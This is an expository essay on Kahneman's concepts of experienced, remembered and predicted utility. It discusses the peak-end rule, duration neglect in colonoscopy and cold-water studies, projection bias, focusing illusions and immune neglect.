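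The danger is greatest when choices are the only data. An economist who infers the utility of the walk from the person's decision to take it can always adjust the numbers to fit. Kahneman and colleagues propose to measure instant utility separately, which makes the claim that tennis spoils the walk testable. Researchers can ask people how they feel during the walk, and might find that those who had played tennis enjoyed it just as much. If those people still judged the day to be worse, the defender could not attribute that judgment to a less enjoyable walk.

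This protects the theory only if the measure is specific. Separability requires instant utility to include fatigue, hope, boredom and anything else that one moment contributes to another, and Kahneman wrote that a purely hedonic concept of instant utility would not be adequate. But a richer concept is harder to measure. Mitrouchev notes that experienced utility in an all-encompassing sense is "hardly operational", and credits the remark to Wakker, one of the economists who devised the axioms. If defenders respond to every awkward result by saying that the ratings missed something, the theory becomes unfalsifiable in practice. To avoid this, they should say in advance what the ratings must capture and how.

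Separability is a judgement about value, so measurements alone could not refute it. The evidence against it would be that people, after careful thought, still valued two profiles differently when only the order of the feelings differed. Defenders could still say that those people were mistaken, but they would need an argument for that.

### Whether it matters when a feeling occurs

Total utility leaves out two of the circumstances on Bentham's list, certainty and nearness in time. It is calculated from a complete profile of what happens, so nothing is uncertain, and the profile has no dates, so nearness cannot count. Most economists, by contrast, think a rational person may discount the future, giving less weight to an outcome the later it comes.

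Kahneman and colleagues attribute this tolerance for discounting to economics' exclusive focus on decisions. A person makes a decision at a particular time, when some outcomes are near and others distant. Total utility isn't tied to a particular date, so there is no present moment from which to measure the delay. Suppose an evening of drinking gives three hours at +4 and the hangover gives eight hours at −2, for a total of −4. Someone who counts tomorrow's feelings at half their value will score the same evening at +4 when the first drink arrives. Discounting therefore favours habits that bring immediate pleasure and later harm, and Kahneman and colleagues regard neutrality about time as better advice for individuals and social planners.

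Mitrouchev replies that people may have personal reasons to weight some times of day more than others. A man feels −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he comes home and plays with his cat. He may think the evening deserves more weight because he values what he does then. But if the evening matters more because it is more pleasant, the 7 already reflects this, and extra weight would count the pleasure twice. If it matters more because he values his cat for reasons beyond how it makes him feel, he is objecting to using experienced utility as the standard.

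Mitrouchev also presents the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument for neutrality. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose a terrible operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, although he knows how much it will hurt. Parfit thought this irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain. He thought the same of a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. Mitrouchev wonders whether a person always needs a reason for such preferences. A taste for one flavour over another seems not to need one, but the man who chose the Tuesday operation will be in agony and will presumably wish he had chosen differently.

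The argument from the absence of a present moment counts against weighting feelings by their distance from now, but not against weighting them by their place in the episode or the life. Someone could consistently hold that the last hour of a journey, or the last decade of a life, counts for more, whatever its date. Kahneman and colleagues say that their reasoning "extends naturally" to early and late parts of an outcome, but acknowledge that one could formulate other models.

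### Lives that get better or worse

The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the order of good and bad moments in a life matters. One life begins with a deprived childhood and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. Another begins happily and slides into misery. Suppose we can match each moment in one life with an equally good moment in the other. Velleman thinks most people would still call the improving life better. He doubts that this is because they imagine the joys of maturity to be greater than those of childhood, since they explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve.

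Anyone who values improvement for its own sake must reject one of the axioms, even when no period is unhappy. Neutral concatenation implies that ten neutral years followed by ten good years are exactly as good as the ten good years alone, and so are the same years in reverse order. A person who prefers the improving sequence must accept that neutral time can change the value of what comes before or after it.

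Velleman's own explanation has less to do with timing than with how the events in a life relate to each other. He asks us to imagine a politician who knows nothing about his life and can choose whether to have ten years of success in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent unless he learned that the later success would reward a long struggle, or that the earlier one would precede a collapse. In another example, a woman has ten unhappy years of marriage, then either divorces and is happy with somebody else or becomes happy in the same marriage. She may feel equally well at each moment either way, but the bad years were wasted if she divorced, whereas they helped build her later happiness if she stayed.

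This is a more serious objection than a preference for rising curves, which a theorist could accommodate by giving later moments more weight. The two marriages have identical profiles, so no rule based only on a profile could tell them apart. Velleman concludes that no formula for combining momentary amounts, even one that accounts for their order, gives the value of a life.

A defender could reply, as worked for tennis, that the goodness of each unhappy year includes its later significance. But the value of a moment would then depend on events that had not yet happened, so nobody could report it at the time. Velleman also thinks it wrong to say that later success makes a miserable youth less miserable. A better defence is that Kahneman and colleagues claim to assess only how an outcome feels, and only where experienced utility is a relevant standard. On that understanding, the two marriages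 have the same total utility, and the remaining dispute is whether total utility is all that matters for welfare.

The objection is also weak for short episodes. It would be odd to say that a dental appointment was better because its worst moment came first and the patient's struggles were rewarded.

Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, questions whether ratings made at the time can contain all the relevant information. In one example, someone delights in a rival's failure and later feels ashamed of that delight. In Kahneman's account, the shame is a later unpleasant moment that lowers the total. Alexandrova argues that the person may also decide that the earlier delight was not happiness, or should not count towards it. In another example, a mountaineer later judges a gruelling expedition to have been as good as life gets, whatever ratings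 she gave on the mountain.

Alexandrova accepts that later reflection cannot change how pleasant a past moment was. She objects to using Kahneman's measure for subjective well-being in general, which includes people's own judgements of their lives. Her examples show that the profile summed by the adding rule can record a person's feelings completely and still omit something the person considers important.

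### Effects outside the episode

Even if total utility is the right standard, the total for a single episode may be a poor guide to which episode is better. If A is better than B, the axioms imply that A followed by an evening is better than B followed by the same evening, but this does not hold if A and B lead to different kinds of evening.

Suppose that A, which ends at its worst, leaves the patient with twenty minutes of unpleasant recollection at −1, while B leaves him with none. Under plain addition, A now totals −80 and B −70. B, the longer procedure, is better overall, although it is worse if we count only the procedures themselves. Temporal monotonicity still holds, because B's complete profile is no longer just A's with some pain added.

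We therefore have to assume personal independence to judge an episode by its own total. An episode is personally independent if it would add the same amount of total utility to any life and would leave the rest of that life unchanged. Separability of instant utilities does not guarantee this. When Kahneman and colleagues answer the tennis objection by saying that the walk's ratings include the effects of the tennis, they concede that the tennis is not personally independent of the walk.

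Mitrouchev suggests adding a condition that two episodes must be far enough apart in time not to affect each other. A gap in time helps with fatigue and a full stomach, but less with memories, which can last for years. Another option is to widen the outcome to include its consequences, as Kahneman and colleagues do when they count the slide shows after a safari as part of the outcome. But the wider outcome will have effects of its own, and only an outcome that extends to the end of the person's life is certain to include them all. Edgeworth's selfish calculator avoided this problem because he added up pleasure from the present into the indefinite future.

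For some comparisons, the effects outside the episode are probably small or known. Volunteers in the cold-water experiment felt more pleasurable relief after the shorter immersion than after the longer one, which strengthened the case for the shorter one. Colonoscopies are harder to compare, because a patient who remembers the procedure as less awful may be more willing to have another when he needs one. The researchers who prolonged the procedure for some patients wanted to find out whether this would happen. If it did, a few extra minutes of discomfort could prevent much greater suffering years later, but a record that ended when the patient left the hospital would have included only the added discomfort.

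## Remembered utility: how an episode is judged afterwards

Remembered utility is a person's judgment of an episode afterwards. It must come from the person who lived through the episode, and it may differ from the total utility calculated from the record. The researchers who prolonged some patients' colonoscopies suspected that people do not judge a past episode by adding up its moments.

Remembered utility is also different from the pleasure or pain of remembering. A man may enjoy telling his friends about a miserable camping trip. His enjoyment is instant utility from telling the story, while the remembered utility of the trip is his judgment that it was dreadful. A widow may likewise judge a holiday with her husband to have been wonderful and still find it painful to remember.

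Some measures of remembered utility blur this distinction. Kahneman and colleagues accept physical signs of emotion, shown when a person is reminded of an episode, as evidence of its remembered utility, but the widow's tears would be a poor guide to how she rates the holiday. Ratings and direct comparisons are safer, and the main experiments relied on them.

Kahneman and colleagues think remembered utility has a biological function of its own. Pain makes an animal withdraw, and the memory of that pain makes it avoid the same situation later. When rats receive repeated electric shocks, the fear they show afterwards depends on the strength of the shocks but not on their duration. A memory that ignores duration may be good enough for survival and reproduction, even if it is a bad way to minimise pain.

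### The peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, remembered utility is close to the average of two instant utilities, the one at the most intense moment and the one at the end:

remembered utility ≈ (peak + end) / 2.

In an unpleasant episode, the peak is the worst moment. The peak-end rule leaves out duration, so if it is right, someone who knows the peak and the end can predict how the episode will be judged afterwards almost as well without knowing how long it lasted. Psychologists call this duration neglect.

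The table applies the rule to the three profiles from the discussion of total utility and to a fourth, D, which is B in reverse order.

| Profile | Contents | Plain sum | Average per minute | Peak-end prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes at −6 | −60 | −6 | −6 |
| B | 10 minutes at −6, then 5 at −2 | −70 | −4.7 | −4 |
| C | 30 minutes at −3 | −90 | −3 | −3 |
| D | 5 minutes at −2, then 10 at −6 | −70 | −4.7 | −6 |

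Although B cannot be better than A, the rule predicts that people will remember B as the milder episode, at −4 against −6.

The average of all the minutes also rates B as better than A, so comparing these two can't show whether people use two moments or all of them. Comparing B with D could, because their sums and averages are identical but D ends at its worst, and the rule predicts that people will remember D as being as bad as A.

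A preference for B doesn't prove that people ignore duration either. Suppose someone adds up every minute but counts the last one six times. A then scores −90 and B scores −80, so this person prefers the longer episode despite being fully sensitive to length. To show duration neglect, researchers need to vary the length of episodes and find that it makes little difference to people's judgments.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, explain the rule by comparing memory to a few photographs instead of a film. Unlike a film, the photographs don't record how long the episode lasted. Kahneman and colleagues later described the result as more like a collage than an exact memory of one instant. The person combines a few striking moments into a representative one and judges the whole episode by it.

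The first evidence came from judgements about other people. Varey and Kahneman showed participants a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes by someone standing in an awkward position or listening to a loud drill. A simple combination of the worst and last ratings accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the participants' overall judgements, and duration accounted for only 3 per cent more. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only adds five minutes of discomfort. They had the ratings written in front of them, so people can neglect duration without having forgotten what happened.

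### Film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman then asked whether people judge their own experiences in the same way. In their first study 32 students watched plotless clips while recording their feelings with the sliding knob. Twelve of the clips had a long version of about a minute and a half and a short version made up of roughly the first third. Each student saw six of these clips in the long version and the other six in the short. After each clip the students marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

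Lengthening the pleasant clips did not reliably change how viewers rated them afterwards. The average rating was 49.7 for the short versions and 52.9 for the long ones. Two clips, of a puppy and of waves breaking on a beach, scored lower when they were longer. The average second-by-second rating of the waves declined but stayed above neutral to the end, so by that measure the extra footage added pleasure, yet viewers rated the longer clip lower afterwards. Each comparison was between two groups of only sixteen viewers, so the result for any single clip is weak evidence.

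Viewers judged the long versions of the unpleasant clips to be worse than the short ones, at 65.3 against 55.2, but their discomfort also grew as the clips went on. The average worst moment was −3.3 in the short versions and −4.6 in the long ones, on a scale that ran down to −7. Fredrickson and Kahneman argued that this result fits the theory because length affected the verdicts only by making the moments worse. The combination of peak and end correlated with the verdicts at .78 for pleasant clips and .69 for unpleasant ones. When they held that combination constant, the correlation between length and verdict was .06 for pleasant clips and −.02 for unpleasant ones.

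They advised caution about these near-zero figures because each viewer contributed only six clips of each kind, and a longer clip gives more opportunity for an extreme moment. The unpleasant clips also provide little evidence about endings, since the peak and end ratings correlated at .91 and the peak alone predicted the verdicts slightly better than the two together.

Another possible problem was that people might take "overall, how much discomfort did you experience?" as a question about the worst moment. In the second study, 96 students instead ranked the clips for a videotape that other people would watch, aiming to keep the viewers' total unpleasantness as low as possible. For that aim, tripling a clip's length should matter a lot. Half the students knew about the task beforehand, and the others ranked the clips from memory.

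On the eight-place ranking, a higher number means a stronger wish to leave the clip out. Lengthening an unpleasant clip moved it from 4.29 to 5.30 among students who knew about the task, and from 4.57 to 5.06 among those who relied on memory. Judging from memory halved the effect of length, but a small, statistically significant effect remained. Kahneman and colleagues slightly overstated the result when they wrote in 1997 that duration had not affected the rankings at all.

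### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, at a Toronto hospital. The patients reported their discomfort each minute during the procedure. Later, they rated the total amount of pain on a ten-point scale and ranked the procedure among other unpleasant events, such as stubbing a toe or an average visit to the dentist. They also said whether they would prefer another colonoscopy or a barium enema.

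The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes and averaged 23. The patients' overall rating of the procedure correlated at .67 with the average of their worst and final ratings, and at .03 with the procedure's length. They judged the procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later, and its length did not significantly affect their judgements either time.

For the 53 patients whom an observer rated instead, the peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at .71 with the patients' later verdicts. The doctors who performed the procedures also rated each patient's overall discomfort, and their ratings correlated at .67 with the patients'. The doctors' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted (a correlation of .05). Asking doctors instead of patients would therefore not correct for duration neglect.

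These correlations compare different patients, most of whom probably had little idea how long a colonoscopy usually takes, so they could hardly take duration into account. The film students, who saw long and short clips in the same session, gave length some weight. The colonoscopy results may therefore understate how much people care about duration when they can compare it with something.

A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties because the researchers control what differs between the groups. Redelmeier and colleagues (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, studied 682 consecutive outpatients who were medically stable and mentally competent. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for about a minute after finishing the examination. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. Nobody told the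 patients about the change.

Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant. They ranked it 4.1 on average among eight unpleasant experiences, where eight was the worst, compared with 4.6 for the other patients. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, about half of all the patients came back for another colonoscopy, and the odds of returning were 1.41 times as high after the longer procedure.

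With a return rate of about 50 per cent, an odds ratio of 1.41 means a difference of eight or nine percentage points. That would be a large benefit from a minute of mild discomfort if the repeat examinations were worth having. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in memory. The researchers adjusted the figure for earlier colonoscopies, the reasons for the examination and any abnormal findings, and its p-value was .038, not far below the conventional limit of .05. The gain in remembered utility was also small, at half a place in a list of eight.

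### Cold water

Patients in the trial had either the longer or the shorter procedure, so none could choose between the two from experience. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) set up such a choice in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, paying 32 male students $10 each to take part. In the short trial, the student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly. Half the students did the short trial first, and all of them did seven minutes of unrelated work after each trial.

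The students believed they would have a third immersion and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial, although the short one would have meant less pain. The researchers repeated the experiment without the discomfort meter, in case constant reporting had drawn attention to the worst and last moments. This time 24 of 37 new students chose the long trial, bringing the proportion across both versions to two thirds.

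The peak-end rule also predicts who will choose the long trial. The worst moments of the two trials were about equally painful, so the rule predicts a preference for the long trial only in people whose pain fell at the end. Of the 21 people whose readings clearly fell, 17 chose the long trial. The rule predicts near-indifference for the other 11, and five of them chose it.

The last 30 seconds of the long trial were still painful on average, but summaries of the experiment can differ on how painful the end was, depending on which students they include. For all 32 students, the average pain reading was 8.34 after 60 seconds and fell by 2.65, to about 5.7 by the end. Kahneman and colleagues gave a figure of 4.4 in 1997, which is the average for the 21 students whose pain clearly fell.

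The researchers considered other reasons for choosing the long trial. No student seems to have wanted to endure more pain to prove their toughness, since all of them took their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. None of them described the final 30 seconds as pleasant. The researchers also doubted that anyone who chose the long trial would have refused a dry towel after 60 seconds to spend another 30 seconds with their hand in the water.

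The students' later comparisons of the trials fit the view that they simply chose the one whose memory they disliked less. On average they rated the long trial as less uncomfortable overall and easier to cope with. Their choices correlated .80 with their ratings of overall discomfort but only .16 with their judgements of duration. But they gave these ratings after choosing, so some of the agreement may come from people justifying their choice.

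The evidence that the students knew which trial was longer is also rather weak. Of the 32 students, 17 identified it correctly, six said it was the shorter one and nine reported no difference. The low correlation between these judgments and the students' choices suggests that the mistakes don't explain the preference. One student noticed the problem while comparing the durations and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

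Schreiber and Kahneman found the same pattern with unpleasant sounds, in an experiment that left participants much less time to forget. Participants heard two sounds in immediate succession and said which they would rather hear again. In one pair, the first sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the second added four seconds at 66 decibels. In pairs like this, participants significantly preferred to repeat the longer sound. Each person made ten decisions, five of them between a long sound and a short one, and the preference did not weaken with practice.

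### Choosing from a description

People choose differently when they see the two episodes side by side. In unpublished experiments, Varey and Kahneman described a long and a short trial to participants, who almost always said they would prefer the short one. Yet when they judged a series of such profiles one at a time, most of them followed the peak-end rule and so rated some plainly worse profiles as better.

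Kahneman and colleagues explain the difference by what people compare. Someone reading descriptions of both trials can see that the long one is the short one plus 30 seconds of pain. Someone choosing from experience compares two overall impressions, which don't include the fact that one episode contains the other. When researchers draw people's attention to duration, everyone agrees that it matters. So people who choose the long immersion are failing to use a fact they have or could easily get, not following a policy of ignoring time.

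This creates a problem for informed consent. If a doctor offered to add a minute of discomfort to the end of a procedure, and explained that the only benefit was a better memory of it, few patients would agree. Patients who had been through both versions would probably mostly ask for the longer one. Their choice would come from a faulty comparison, even though people usually trust a preference based on experience more than one based on a description. The 1993 researchers thought there might be no straightforward answer to which preference a doctor should respect.

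The described choice seems to me the better guide to how much pain the patient will suffer, because it is based on all the same facts plus one more.

It leaves out any later benefit of the milder memory, such as the patient returning for an examination he needs. A doctor could mention that benefit in the description too.

### Later tests of the rule

The early researchers noted that the rule might not always hold. The 1993 cold-water report suggests that duration may count when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect, and that the opening moments may sometimes dominate. It also says that a peak can lose its influence, as when someone enjoys hoping for a good result and then gets a bad one. Kahneman and colleagues added in 1997 that the episodes they had studied were all short, that the participants were passive, and that none of the episodes mixed pleasure with pain.

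An earlier experiment by Fredrickson suggests that an ending matters because people see it as the end, and not just because it is recent. Her participants talked with a new acquaintance for three half-hour sessions. Among those who believed the relationship would then be over, their view of it closely matched how they had felt in the last conversation. Among those who expected to meet again, there was no such match. In a review published in 2000, Fredrickson called the evidence for the peak-end rule "robust, but qualified", and suggested that the moments with the most personal meaning would turn out to dominate people's judgements.

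Tully and Meyvis argued in *Questioning the end effect* (2016) that endings do not inherently get too much weight. Researchers who compare reports from daily life with later summaries have also found that the influence of peaks and ends depends on the wording of the question and on whether a "peak" means a moment, a day or a week. Anyone applying the peak-end rule to a holiday or a year therefore has to decide how long the worst "moment" lasts.

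The largest summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, which combines 174 effect sizes. The correlation between the peak-end score and people's later judgements was .581, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .487 to .661, and it was robust across the conditions they examined. The peak and end predicted judgements better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability did. Duration had essentially no effect.

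However, the average of all moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and end did. There was already a hint of this in the film study, where Fredrickson and Kahneman calculated each viewer's average feeling, found that it added nothing new, and kept the peak and end because they were simpler. In most episodes the worst moment, the last moment and the average rise and fall together, so a high correlation for one of them is weak evidence that people use that one.

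The evidence is therefore stronger for duration neglect than for the exact peak-end formula. If people judged an episode by the sum of its moments, its length would matter, but across many studies it hardly does. If they judge by some kind of average, the peak-end rule is one convenient approximation to it. An average and the peak-end rule both predict that a milder ending will improve the memory of a painful episode, but their predictions differ for cases like B and D, where only the order changes.

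### Whether the memory is mistaken

Kahneman and Riis describe the conflict between moments and memories as one between two selves. The "experiencing self" lives through each moment, and the "remembering self" judges the episode afterwards, for example when somebody asks how a holiday was. The selves are a metaphor for two perspectives that one person can take. The remembering self's perspective has a great practical advantage, because the moments vanish and people have only their memories to think about or learn from.

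Kahneman and Riis give the example of a music lover who listens with delight to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end that makes a horrible noise. They argue that the noise ruined only the memory, not the whole experience as people say, because it could not undo half an hour of pleasure. They conclude that the remembering self is "sometimes simply wrong".

This is correct as a claim about pleasure, since the listener is factually wrong if he says that he did not enjoy the symphony. But a symphony is a whole with an ending, and he may mean that he wanted to hear a complete performance and did not. Someone who listened to half an hour of birdsong before the same noise would have less reason to call the experience ruined.

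Memories also guide behaviour. Kahneman and Riis cite a study by Wirtz and colleagues in which the enjoyment people recalled from a vacation differed substantially from what they had reported during it. Recalled enjoyment predicted whether they wanted to repeat the vacation, but the enjoyment reported during it did not. An inaccurate memory can therefore lead people to repeat a vacation they enjoyed less than they remember.

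Similar gaps appear when people judge their whole lives. Kahneman and Riis report that, looking back, Japanese-American students rated their well-being lower than white American students did, but the two groups gave equivalent reports in the moment. They suspect that habits of self-description explain many such differences. Across eighteen rich Western countries, average self-rated health correlated at .85 with life satisfaction but was almost uncorrelated with life expectancy (−.03). The French rated their health much lower than Americans did, but lived three years longer.

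Even so, Kahneman and Riis argue that evaluations matter in their own right, because they affect decisions and because people care deeply about the story of their lives. They explicitly abandon Kahneman's 1999 position that evaluations are merely bad measurements of experience, and propose measuring experience and evaluation separately. They offer no general rule for deciding which one is well-being when the two diverge, though they think most people would care more about experience when comparing a cheerful but dissatisfied nation with a satisfied but gloomy one.

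Alexandrova's examples give another reason to take evaluations seriously, because looking back can add information as well as lose it. After her gruelling expedition, the mountaineer may know things nobody could have known on the mountain, such as what the climb led to and how it fits with the rest of what she cares about. Her later judgement can then be better informed than the ratings it conflicts with.

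This does not justify the students' choice of the longer immersion. Nothing they learned afterwards gave the last 30 seconds a purpose, and the researchers found no comment mentioning any advantage in them. The choices from descriptions suggest that most people would abandon the preference once they saw the two trials compared. The mountaineer, by contrast, would probably not change her mind if she saw an hourly chart of her misery, since she never claimed to have been comfortable.

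A remembered verdict can be an estimate of how much pleasure or pain an episode contained, in which case the full record can prove it wrong. It can also be a judgement of what the episode was worth, for which the record is only one consideration. Showing people the record and asking whether they stand by their verdict would help show which they meant.

This test would be imperfect, because the mountaineer might stand by her judgement only because she can't bear to think that she suffered for nothing, and someone who changes their mind might be giving up a sound opinion because of a graph. For the narrower purpose of estimating pleasure and pain, Kahneman and colleagues suggest the simpler method of asking people separately how long the episode lasted and how they felt on average during it. Multiplying the two answers restores duration to the calculation, but people still have to remember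 both correctly, and in the cold-water experiment nearly half the students could not say which trial had been longer.

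## Predicted utility: what people expect to enjoy

When people choose a holiday, they guess how much they will enjoy it. This guess is their predicted utility. They base it partly on memories of earlier holidays, so a biased memory can produce a biased guess. Like other beliefs, predicted utility can be true or false. If a woman expects to enjoy a concert but is bored throughout, her expectation was wrong.

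To check a forecast, researchers need to know what it predicts. "I'll enjoy the concert" might refer to the listener's feelings during the concert, their opinion of it a week later or its effect on their life as a whole. Someone who expects to remember a painful procedure as fairly mild, because it will end gently, may be right about the memory but still misjudge how much the procedure will hurt. Many of the studies below compare forecasts with later ratings of general happiness or life satisfaction, which are not the same as the sum of a person's feelings at each moment.

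Researchers find out what people expect to enjoy either by asking them or by inferring it from their choices. If an office worker orders a chocolate bar for next Tuesday, he presumably expects to enjoy it then. But this inference assumes that he chooses what he expects to enjoy, so it can't be used to test that assumption. Researchers can check explicit forecasts against what happens, but the forecasts people make, even privately, may not match what they really believe. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, point out that people sometimes exaggerate a forecast because doing so is useful. A student may tell herself that failing algebra would ruin her life because this gets her to the library, and a pessimist may expect the worst so as to be pleasantly surprised.

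### Projection from the present state

How much a person enjoys something depends on the state they are in, such as hungry or full, and people often have to predict their enjoyment in a state different from their present one. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Their formula is

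predicted value = (1 − a) × value in the future state + a × value in the present state,

where a is a number from 0 to 1. A person with a = 0 predicts correctly, and a person with a = 1 expects to have exactly the tastes he has now. If we subtract the present value from both sides, the formula says that the predicted change is (1 − a) times the real one.

Suppose a hungry man buys food to eat after a big lunch tomorrow. A large portion is worth 8 to him when he is hungry and 2 when he is full, a small portion is worth 4 in both states, and they cost the same. If he gives equal weight to his current hunger and his future fullness (a = 0.5), he predicts that the large portion will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 and the small one 4. He buys the large portion and gets 2, but the small one would have given him 4.

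In general, he predicts a value of 2 + 6a for the large portion, so he makes the wrong choice only if a is above one third. With a = 0.2 he would expect 3.2, which is still too high, but he would buy the small portion. The bias can also be harmless in the other direction. A sated man with a = 0.5 who is shopping for a hungry evening values the large portion at 5 instead of 8, but still buys it.

The psychologists Read and van Leeuwen ran an experiment similar to this example. They offered office workers a snack to be delivered in a week, either late in the afternoon, when the workers could expect to be hungry, or just after lunch. Some workers chose while hungry and others just after lunch. The table gives the percentage who picked an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a Mars bar, over an apple or a banana.

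| State when choosing | Expecting to be hungry | Expecting to be sated |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Sated | 56 | 26 |

Loewenstein and colleagues treat the choices of the two groups whose present and future states matched as showing what people really want in each state. On that reading, hunger raises the share choosing the unhealthy snack by 52 percentage points. Expecting to be sated lowered that share by 36 points among hungry workers, and expecting to be hungry raised it by 30 points among sated workers. Both groups anticipated the change but underestimated it. Nobody stated a forecast, so these expectations are inferred from choices. The error evidently persists despite people's long experience of being hungry.

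Some of the other evidence concerns forecasts of behaviour, not of pleasure. People who own a coffee mug typically demand more for it than people without one will pay. In one experiment, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein found an average selling price of $6.37 and an average buying price of $1.85. They rewarded each side for guessing the other's price accurately. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask $4.39. Both guesses were too close to the guesser's own price, as the formula predicts. But a price measures decision utility, so these people mispredicted how much weight the mug would carry in somebody's choice. The experiment does not show whether they were also wrong about how much anyone enjoys owning a mug.

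Loewenstein and colleagues use the formula to explain some common regrets. The appeal of a tent varies from day to day, and a shopper who feels like camping today will overestimate how often he will feel like it later. If he had only one chance to buy, he would be as likely to wrongly pass up a tent as to wrongly buy one. But he can go back to the shop many times, and he will buy the tent if he is enthusiastic enough on any one visit. Since returning a tent is harder than buying it, people will on average end up with too many.

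Another application is getting used to a standard of living. Suppose a woman has 30 to spend over two years. Her enjoyment each year is the square root of the amount by which her spending exceeds what she is used to. She starts out used to nothing, and by the second year she is fully used to what she spent in the first. Her best plan is to spend 5 and then 25, which gives √5 + √20, or about 6.7. In the extreme case where a = 1, she doesn't foresee getting used to her spending, so she plans to spend 15 each year and expects 2 × √15, or about 7.7. She actually gets √15 in the first year and nothing in the second, about 3.9 in all. Loewenstein and colleagues prove that anyone whose a is above zero plans to spend too much too early, provided that the best plan doesn't begin with breaking an old habit.

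The formula is a simplification, as they acknowledge. It uses one value of a for every kind of state, which implies that a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at imagining thirst and addiction. It also doesn't allow a full person to be better at imagining hunger than a hungry person is at imagining fullness.

### Attention and the California study

Even people whose tastes will not change can mispredict what they will enjoy by thinking about the wrong things. For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) recruited 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life overall and with eleven aspects of it, on a scale from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

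The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after adjustment for demographic differences between the samples.

| Aspect rated | Difference in residents' own ratings | Difference Midwesterners predicted | Difference Californians predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
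| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in both regions wrongly expected Californians to be more satisfied with their lives. They correctly expected Californians to be far happier with their winters, but those winters had little effect on how Californians rated their lives.

Schkade and Kahneman call the error a focusing illusion. A student in Ohio who imagines living in Los Angeles thinks about what would be different, so she gives climate a lot of weight, while a student who lives in Los Angeles and is asked how satisfied she is thinks about her grades, money and friends. In line with this, students rated climate as more important to someone living in the other region than to someone living in their own (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale). The predicted difference in overall satisfaction was no longer statistically significant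 when Schkade and Kahneman controlled for predicted satisfaction with the climate, or when they controlled for cultural opportunities alone. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, since, as they note, students who thought of California as a better place in general might have rated everything about it higher.

They also asked 119 students how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic guessed bad moods 43 per cent of the time and good ones 32 per cent. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed bad moods 20 per cent of the time and good ones 53 per cent. Presumably the second group had seen that person enjoy lunch or complain about a television programme, and so did not think only of the wheelchair.

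The California result is problematic as evidence about experienced utility because the students rated their satisfaction with life, not their feelings from moment to moment. Schkade and Kahneman think that the two regions probably do differ in how pleasant they are to experience, and that "it is not nice to be cold and wet" even when everyone else is too. The students' forecasts were wrong about how Californians judge their lives, but they might still have been right about the total utility of living there if sunshine makes many ordinary moments slightly better. Experience sampling in both regions could settle this.

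They conclude that "nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think". Taken literally, this is too strong, because some things, such as severe pain, hold a person's attention whether or not anyone asks about them. They add in a footnote that the problem is less severe for things that really are important.

### Neglected adaptation and the tenure study

People get used to many changes, good and bad, and tend not to expect this. Gilbert and colleagues ran six studies of how long people expect to feel bad, or good, after an event. In one, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after winning or being refused tenure, a permanent post at their university. They expected the decision to affect their happiness more, and for longer, than it seemed to have affected former assistant professors, who reported how happy they were after winning or being refused it. The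 other studies found the same for the end of a romance, an electoral defeat, unflattering feedback about one's personality, an account of a child's death and rejection by an employer.

Gilbert and colleagues list several reasons why people might overestimate how long a feeling will last. For example, people may start from the first shock and not adjust enough for the passage of time. The researchers focus on immune neglect, which is people's failure to anticipate how well they will explain away bad news. A man whose fiancée leaves him soon decides that she was never right for him. This makes him feel better only if he doesn't notice himself doing it, and because he doesn't notice, he won't expect it to happen next time.

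This explanation can be tested because the defences should work better in some situations than in others. A rejection, for example, is easier to explain away when there is an excuse to hand. Gilbert and colleagues found that people's recovery depended on whether the situation suited these defences, but people predicted equally long-lasting distress in both cases. Immune neglect applies only to bad events, because people have no similar urge to talk themselves out of being pleased. It therefore cannot explain why people overestimate how long good news will please them.

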